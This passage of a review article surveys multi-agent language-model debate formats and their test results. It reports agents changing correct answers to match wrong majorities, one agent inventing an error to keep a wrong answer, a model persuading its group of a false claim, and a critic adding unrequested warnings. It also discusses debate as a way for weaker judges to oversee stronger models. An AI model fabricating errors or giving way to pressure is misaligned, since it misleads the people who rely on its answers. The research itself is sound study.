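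Tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave similar gains over standard debate. Claude's accuracy rose from 49.3% to 62.6% in mathematics and from 61.7% to 68.3% on general questions. A mixed group of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also improved. These models are among the most capable debaters in these trials, though not the leading models of late 2026. The comparisons with stronger models did not include a vote, so they don't show whether debate was worth the extra computation.

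When Wu and colleagues removed one component at a time, accuracy fell most without the controller that chooses peers. They never tested the system without agents rechecking their own work and examining their peers' arguments, so the contribution of that part is unknown.

### Why it is hard to filter out bad changes afterwards

A designer can influence an agent's answer before it changes by choosing what the agent reads. They might instead let agents change their answers freely and then block the harmful changes, using the stated reasons or some other signal. Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that blocking the harmful changes is as hard as knowing the correct answer.

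A change of answer is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that separates harmful changes from the rest also separates right original answers from wrong ones. If A moves from 408 to 398, the filter can block the move with confidence only if it can identify 408 as right, and debate would add little to a system that could do that.

How well a filter works then depends on how well a model's signals reveal whether its answer was right. Hu measured this on multiple-choice questions with six models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A signal's score is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. Signals from larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 72 billion parameters, did not score above this range.

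Hu also gives a formula that converts such a score into rates of blocked changes, assuming the signal follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers. At a balanced setting, a filter with a score of 0.72 blocks 66% of harmful changes and 34% of beneficial ones. A filter with a score of 0.89 blocks 81% of harmful changes and 19% of beneficial ones. If agents make 20 harmful and 80 beneficial changes, the weaker filter prevents about 13 errors but blocks 27 corrections, which makes the group less accurate. The stronger filter prevents about 16 errors and blocks 15 corrections, a net gain of about one correct answer. A filter helps more when most changes are harmful, but in that case discouraging all changes would also help.

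Several attempts to do better failed. A filter based on stated confidence blocked about 95% of harmful changes but also most beneficial ones. Hu also altered the models' activations along the direction associated with being right, hoping they would keep only their correct answers. Within the useful range, this changed how often the models revised their answers but affected harmful and beneficial changes about equally.

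The most worrying result for structured critique formats comes from a test of models' stated reasons. Hu collected Qwen2.5-7B's explanations for 452 changes of answer, 333 of them harmful, and trained a classifier to identify the harmful ones. It scored 0.46, no better than guessing. On this evidence, an agent's stated reason for switching won't reveal whether the switch was a mistake.

However, the test gave reasons little chance to be useful. Hu's agents learned only how many peers had chosen another option and, in some runs, how confident those peers were, so they had no arguments to respond to and little to cite. The classifier also used only which words appeared, so it could not check whether a step was true. If A wrote that 7 × 4 = 18, the classifier could not detect the error, though a calculator could.

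The best argument for formats that require specific grounds is probably that a ground someone can check provides information about who was right. Hu's argument rules out a good filter only when good information of this kind is missing. The format also identifies the line to check. A computer can easily check mathematics or code. Checking a claim against a medical guideline takes a reliable reference, and for a judgment about an essay there may be nothing to check against except another model's opinion.

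Hu also estimated how good a filter would have to be to save a whole group. In a simplified model, agents adopt the most popular answer, weighted by confidence. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right, *μ* the share of wrong agents that agree on the same wrong answer, and *r* the confidence of wrong agents relative to right ones. The right answer has a weight of *p*, and its main rival has a weight of *μr*(1 − *p*). They are equal when

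*p*\* = *μr* / (1 + *μr*).

Across four models, *μ* averaged about 0.61 and *r* about 0.95, which puts the tipping point at 0.37. Groups in which a larger share of agents start with the right answer tend towards the truth, and the others tend towards a shared mistake. In simulations of groups that started with at least four wrong agents for every right one, a filter with a score of 0.89 still left 41% stuck on a confident wrong answer. The score had to reach about 0.96 to prevent nearly all such failures. Hu presents the model as an illustration, but the tipping point it predicts is close to the one in live debates.

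### Deciding in advance what would justify a change

Hu concludes that designers should add information before agents revise, for example from an external checker or peers that don't all make the same mistake. Agents made harmful changes about 2.2 times as often when all the peers they saw agreed on a wrong answer as when the peers were divided.

Another suggestion is that, before seeing its peers' answers, each agent writes down what would justify changing its own. After solving 17 × 24, agent A might write that it will switch if someone finds an error in 17 × 20, in 17 × 4 or in their sum. If A later switches to 398 because two other agents chose that answer, it breaks its own rule. An ordinary explanation is easier to fit to the new answer because the agent writes it after reading its peers' answers.

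Hu tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on school science questions. The model, acting as its own judge, marked about 37% of 76 harmful changes as violations of the earlier commitment. Simpler checks for keywords, or for whether the reason was social or based on evidence, had missed these cases. At best, the commitment helps identify harmful changes but doesn't prevent them, since the model changed its answer about as often with it (29.1% of the time) as without it (31.4%). With wording that put more emphasis on changing, the rate rose to 40.2%.

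The 37% figure is hard to interpret because Hu gives no matching figure for beneficial changes. If the judge marks beneficial changes as violations just as often, a violation doesn't indicate whether the change was a mistake. The figure is also surprisingly low, since the peers in this experiment offered no evidence and one might expect most changes to violate a sensible commitment. Perhaps the model wrote commitments too vague to break, or reworked the question and made a new mistake. Hu calls the result preliminary because it comes from one model and one run, and wants humans to check the judgments.

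Even a precise commitment would catch only some of the failures in the multiplication example. It would expose A if A switched because it was outnumbered. But if A switched because it accepted the line 17 × 4 = 58, its stated reason could be that B had found an error in A's product. The commitment allows that kind of reason, so someone would still have to check the multiplication.

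## Trials of formats that assign opposition or record dissent

An agent that must justify every change of answer can still agree with its peers whenever it finds a reason. Some designers remove that option by telling agents to criticize their peers or argue for a fixed side. Others let the group decide as usual but require it to record who disagreed and why. Assigned opposition should produce more objections, and a record should preserve them. Among Shu's code judges, most objections disappeared after one round.

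### Critics who have to find a flaw

The simplest format assigns one agent to oppose the others. *RedDebate* (2025), which uses debate to make models' responses safer, instructs a "devil" agent to reject its peers' answers whether or not they are correct, and to keep opposing them even if they improve. Liang and colleagues' negative debater has a similar role.

In Pecher's master's thesis, *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), each agent answers a question, criticizes every other agent's answer, and then revises its own after reading the criticism it received. The critique prompt tells agents to point out errors in facts or reasoning and doesn't ask whether they agree. The design draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people are lazy when arguing for their own views but vigilant when judging other people's. If the same is true of models,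 one-sided critics should catch errors that more agreeable ones would let pass.

In the main test, Mistral Large (675 billion parameters), Nemotron Nano 3 (30 billion), Qwen3 Coder (30 billion) and Ministral 3 (3 billion) debated 100 questions about common misconceptions for four rounds. Their scores rose overall and moved closer together. When Pecher replaced the criticism with irrelevant information, the larger models' scores hardly changed and the smaller models' scores fell. Scores barely changed when each model revised alone, and groups of four copies of one model did not improve. The gain therefore seems to have required real criticism from different models, although each condition had only three runs and Pecher did no significance tests.

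The thesis doesn't compare its critics with ones allowed to agree, so it can't show that the instruction to find flaws helped. Weaker models may instead have learned the answers from stronger ones. On ten questions that Pecher examined by hand, the three smaller models gave 21 more right answers over four rounds of debate than when revising alone, while Mistral Large gave 7 fewer.

Pecher also checked whether each criticism on these ten questions supported the right answer. About 43% did not, and the share was 77% for criticisms of answers that were still wrong after revision. In one debate, Qwen3 Coder gradually convinced the whole group that Mistral Large was a Qwen3 Coder model, although the debate's records showed otherwise.

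Critics' minor complaints can also clutter a correct answer. Nemotron Nano 3 correctly answered that swallowed chewing gum passes through the body. After four rounds of criticism it still chose that answer, but it had added warnings about blockages, vulnerable groups and excessive swallowing to its explanation.

### Scoring the whole debate

*FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines a prompt against conformity with a new way of choosing the final answer. The prompt warns agents that some of their peers may be malicious. Each agent must explain its own reasoning, identify the exact errors in its peers' reasoning, check whether it made the same ones, and decide whether to change its answer. It must not cite the majority as a reason, and it must keep its answer if it can't tell whether the others are right.

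The system then scores every answer given during the debate. An answer earns 20 points for each agent that gives it in round 0. In later rounds, it earns 30 points when an agent switches to it and 20 when an agent keeps it, and loses 25 when an agent abandons it. The system divides the points from round *k* by *k* + 1, because Cui and colleagues expect more conformity as a debate goes on.

Here is how the scoring would work for 17 × 24, where A starts with 408 and B and C with 398.

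| | Points for 408 | Points for 398 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 20 | 40 |
| After round 1, if B moves to 408 | 20 + 10 + 15 = 45 | 40 − 12.5 + 10 = 37.5 |
| After round 1, if A moves to 398 | 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 | 40 + 15 + 10 + 10 = 75 |

The rule scores every change of answer as if the agent had found a mistake. The answer 408 wins if B finds its mistake, but if A gives way, 398 wins by even more than it would have if A had stood firm. The scoring therefore relies on the prompt to make agents change their answers only for good reasons.

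Cui and colleagues tested the prompt and the scoring separately. Most groups had four agents running Qwen1.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B. The groups for the hardest mathematics had three, running Qwen1.5-7B or DeepSeek-V3. The two columns cover different sets of tests.

| Prompt and decision rule | One round of debate | Two rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, final vote | 54.1% | 62.7% |
| Prompt against conformity, final vote | 55.7% | 62.5% |
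| Ordinary prompt, scoring | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Prompt against conformity, scoring | 64.4% | 70.4% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the scoring. With a final vote, the prompt against conformity made almost no difference.

The scoring may work mainly because it gives the first answers so much weight. In other studies, a vote on those answers often beat a vote after debate. Cui and colleagues illustrate this problem themselves, but they don't compare their scoring with a vote on the first answers. Groups of four can also tie, in which case the final vote picks an answer at random or takes the first one. When the researchers stopped half the agents from receiving their peers' messages, accuracy with the scoring held steady and sometimes rose slightly. They attribute this to agents seeing fewer wrong answers.

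The prompt against conformity also had drawbacks. On one set of mathematics problems, weaker models given this prompt failed to switch to correct reasoning, and on logic and knowledge questions the scoring worked better with the ordinary prompt. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that their instruction against adopting peers' answers suppressed good changes as well as bad ones.

One published transcript shows how an instruction to name errors can lead an agent to keep a wrong answer. In the problem, Raymond was born 158,360 years before Samantha and had a son at the age of 248,911. Samantha is now 343,769, and the question is how long ago the son was born. The answer is 343,769 + 158,360 − 248,911 = 253,218 years. An agent given the instruction described a peer's method as subtracting 248,911 from 343,769 and adding 158,360, which is correct. It then followed the required format by making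 up an error that "leads to a negative result", and kept its own wrong answer, 94,858.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Psychologists have asked whether a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, does as much good as a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in which participants discussed a compensation case with three others, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant, and the third argued against the participant's view, either as a sincere dissenter or, using the same arguments, as an assigned devil's advocate. The devil's advocate mostly led participants to think of more support for their original view and didn't broaden their thinking.

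Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared the effects of a sincere dissenter and a devil's advocate on the number and quality of solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better, whether or not people knew the advocate's real opinion. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that someone who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, whereas you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. According to research summarized in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people also struggle to defend points they don't believe and may raise only superficial objections.

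A devil's advocate can still be useful in a group whose members already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three people make a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options. A devil's advocate made groups less likely to stick with a losing choice if their members had started with different preferences.

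These findings may not carry over to language models. In Nemeth's first experiment the arguments were identical, so the difference came from knowing that the advocate was playing a part. An agent in a debate usually can't see its peers' instructions, so it doesn't have that reason to discount what they write. But hidden opposition may not achieve much either. When Qian secretly told one agent to oppose another, the other agent disagreed far more often but hardly ever changed its answer.

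Models do not necessarily argue worse for a position they reject. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models were more persuasive when they defended their own earlier beliefs, but raters comparing pairs of arguments judged those that went against the model's beliefs to be higher in quality. The questions were subjective, so the study can't show which arguments were true.

Still, an objection made on orders is weaker evidence than a voluntary one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and a critic who is free to agree objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If this critic objects, the chance that the answer is right falls to

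(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%.

A critic told to object always objects, so the objection alone leaves the chance at 70% until someone checks what the critic wrote.

### Fixed sides and a judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who could be a person or a weaker model. They wanted a way to supervise systems more capable than the judge, and hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. Neither debater can capitulate, because the format doesn't allow them to concede. The judge must instead work out which side is right when one of them is defending a falsehood by design.

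Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who could not read the passage that the debaters were quoting. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts, they also tried a lone "consultant" arguing for one answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues reported smaller gains from debate when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Part of the benefit that Khan and colleagues found therefore probably came from debaters showing the judge hidden evidence.

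A second debater also limits the damage from a persuasive but mistaken adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B judged claims about Covid-19 and the climate. A single adviser arguing for the right answer improved their accuracy more than debate did, but one arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and model judges. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would make the same claim in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted its side.

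Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultant left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The starting accuracy was low partly because the design had about half the judges begin with a false belief about the topic. The 57.6% reached after debate is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the second question concerned a related fact that the debaters had not discussed, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

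Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss the debate with one another, and found that judges can still give way when they confer, even though fixed sides keep the debaters from doing so. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, even when the judges with the correct answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

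*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a debate format in which the critic may agree with the proposer. One copy of a model proposes an answer, and a second copy, the critic, decides whether it is right. Both then argue their case to a weaker judge. In the comparison condition, the judge hears only from the proposer. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score for telling right answers from wrong ones that gives equal weight to recognizing each kind.

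| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points. The small differences in the second and third rows were not statistically significant.

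In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones. A useful critic might, for example, supply an input that makes a program fail, so the judge can work through it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking after seeing a critique. They summarized the critic's disagreement as testimony, which is close to deferring to it.

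A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. No critic in the experiment was told to disagree, so it doesn't show whether the critics were useful because they were free to agree. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. But the experiment did include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are stronger than most models studied in this field, though newer models had overtaken them by late 2026.

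### Writing down what the minority thought

Recording dissent doesn't require anyone to disagree. A group might answer 398 to our multiplication question but note that A still holds 408 because 7 × 4 is 28. It could also say that it will reopen the question if someone confirms that 17 × 4 is 68. A person with a calculator could then correct the answer in seconds.

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, builds a whole procedure around such records, called Deliberative Collective Intelligence. It has four agents with different roles. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer looks for new options, the Challenger tests them, and the Integrator combines the results. Every message has to include at least one of 14 labelled moves:

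- frame, clarify or reframe the problem;
- propose an idea, extend one, or start a separate discussion of part of the problem;
- ask a question or challenge a claim;
- bridge two positions, synthesize the discussion, or bring back the result of a separate discussion;
- ground a point in evidence or update one's own position;
- recommend a decision.

The agents first make proposals privately, much as in round 0. The system merges duplicates, and the agents then challenge and revise the remaining options and score them against set criteria. Discussion ends if one option is far enough ahead, has enough support or faces no fatal objection. If none of these conditions holds after the last round, as happened in 51% of sessions, a fixed series of tie-breaking rules picks a winner.

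The previous formats also make agents give reasons, in claim-and-ground fields, but this format includes the losing side's reasons in the final decision. The decision lists the chosen option, unresolved objections, a minority report with the dissenters' reasons and confidence, next steps, and conditions for reopening the question. Prakash proves that the procedure always finishes, since it limits the number of rounds, options and separate discussions, but does not claim that the result will be right.

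Prakash tested the procedure on 45 open-ended tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning switched off. Gemini 3 Flash scored the results from 1 to 10 without being told which system had produced them.

| Type of task (number) | Structured deliberation | Unstructured debate | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining scattered information (5) | 9.56 | 9.03 | 9.25 |
| Revising after late evidence (5) | 9.24 | 8.45 | 9.60 |
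| Finding risks (5) | 8.48 | 7.83 | 8.85 |
| Competing valid positions (5) | 8.15 | 8.24 | 8.87 |
| Policy analysis (10) | 8.55 | 8.03 | 8.82 |
| Software design (10) | 8.13 | 5.78 | 8.73 |
| Routine decisions (5) | 5.39 | 8.58 | 7.88 |
| All tasks (45) | 8.24 | 7.75 | 8.84 |

Structured deliberation scored 0.95 points higher than unstructured debate on the 40 non-routine tasks, a significant difference. But over 60% of that advantage came from the ten software tasks, where debate did unusually badly. On the other 30 non-routine tasks, the average advantage was about 0.5 points. It was also about 0.5 points across all 45 tasks, where the difference was not significant.

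A single agent scored 0.60 points higher than structured deliberation overall, which was also a significant difference. Structured deliberation used about 62 times as many tokens per task (237,565 against 3,809). Routine tasks explain only part of the score gap, since the single agent still leads by about 0.36 points without them. Structured deliberation scored higher only on the five tasks that required combining scattered information, by 0.31 points.

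The test doesn't show that recording dissent improves decisions. On tasks with competing valid positions, where a minority report should be most useful, structured deliberation scored slightly below ordinary debate. The single agent also mentioned more objections per task (7.3 against 3.8) and more risks (10.5 against 4.3). Prakash did not test whether the minority reports were correct or whether readers made better decisions with them. Versions without the roles, the labelled moves or the procedure for reaching a decision scored at least as well as the full system, though the differences were not significant.

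The system wrote a minority report in 98% of sessions, and the agents sometimes invented disagreements on straightforward tasks, so a reader can't identify doubtful decisions by the presence of a report. Assigned opposition has the same weakness. A reader has to judge each report by its content, so the most useful part is probably a specific, checkable condition for reopening the question.

Prakash argues that the records justify the cost when a decision needs an audit trail. That seems reasonable for some institutions, but a cheaper system could save each agent's first answer and reasons without the deliberation. The comparison systems produced no minority reports, but Prakash doesn't report asking them for any.

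### When the minority should win

A record of dissent can correct an answer only if someone acts on it. In the simplest case, where either the majority or the minority is right, reversing the majority's decision gains one correct answer if the minority is right and loses one if it is wrong. If a fraction *p* of *n* reversals are right, the net gain is *n*(2*p* − 1) correct answers, so reversals help only when more than half are right.

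*Minority Sentinel* measures how often a lone dissenter is right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six tests of science, mathematics, commonsense and factual knowledge, then debated each for two rounds. They still disagreed two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. Always siding with the dissenter would have lowered accuracy, but doing so only when the dissenter was right would have raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

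The researchers trained a small classifier built from decision trees to choose when to reverse the vote. It used 22 features of the debate, including how often agents changed sides, whether the dissenter held its position and introduced new arguments, and how much support each side's reasoning received. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features, such as a score for each side's reasoning. For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o read the full transcripts and decide each split itself.

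| Who decides | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Share right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o reading the transcript | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 points |
| Always the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 points |

GPT-4o rescued more right answers than the classifier, but it lost even more by overturning correct majorities. The researchers think it shares the debaters' blind spots. The classifier was also much more selective, because the researchers set its threshold high enough to preserve at least 95% of correct majorities. It reversed only 48 of the 686 votes. GPT-4o had no such threshold, and might have done better if it had overturned majorities only when its confidence was high.

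The classifier did best on grade-school mathematics, where a dissenter can point to an arithmetic error or add a missing calculation. All 11 of its reversals there were right, compared with three of five on commonsense questions. Most of its success didn't depend on the eight features drawn from GPT-4o's assessments, since it still made 32 right reversals and 7 wrong ones without them.

The 1.71-point gain is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each test based on the same predictions they then used to measure the gain. The best single threshold for all six tests, also chosen in hindsight, gave a gain of 1.08 points. Training and tuning the classifier also require questions with known answers. The classifier cannot help when all the agents have settled on the same wrong answer by the end of the debate.

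Assigned roles may make that dissent harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini was assigned the role of "Rigorous Auditor" and told to resist conformity, and it was the dissenter in six of the nine wrong reversals. That may be because it dissented more often than the others. But an agent told to hold out will tend to do so whether it is right or wrong, and the classifier uses persistence as one of the signs that a dissenter should win.
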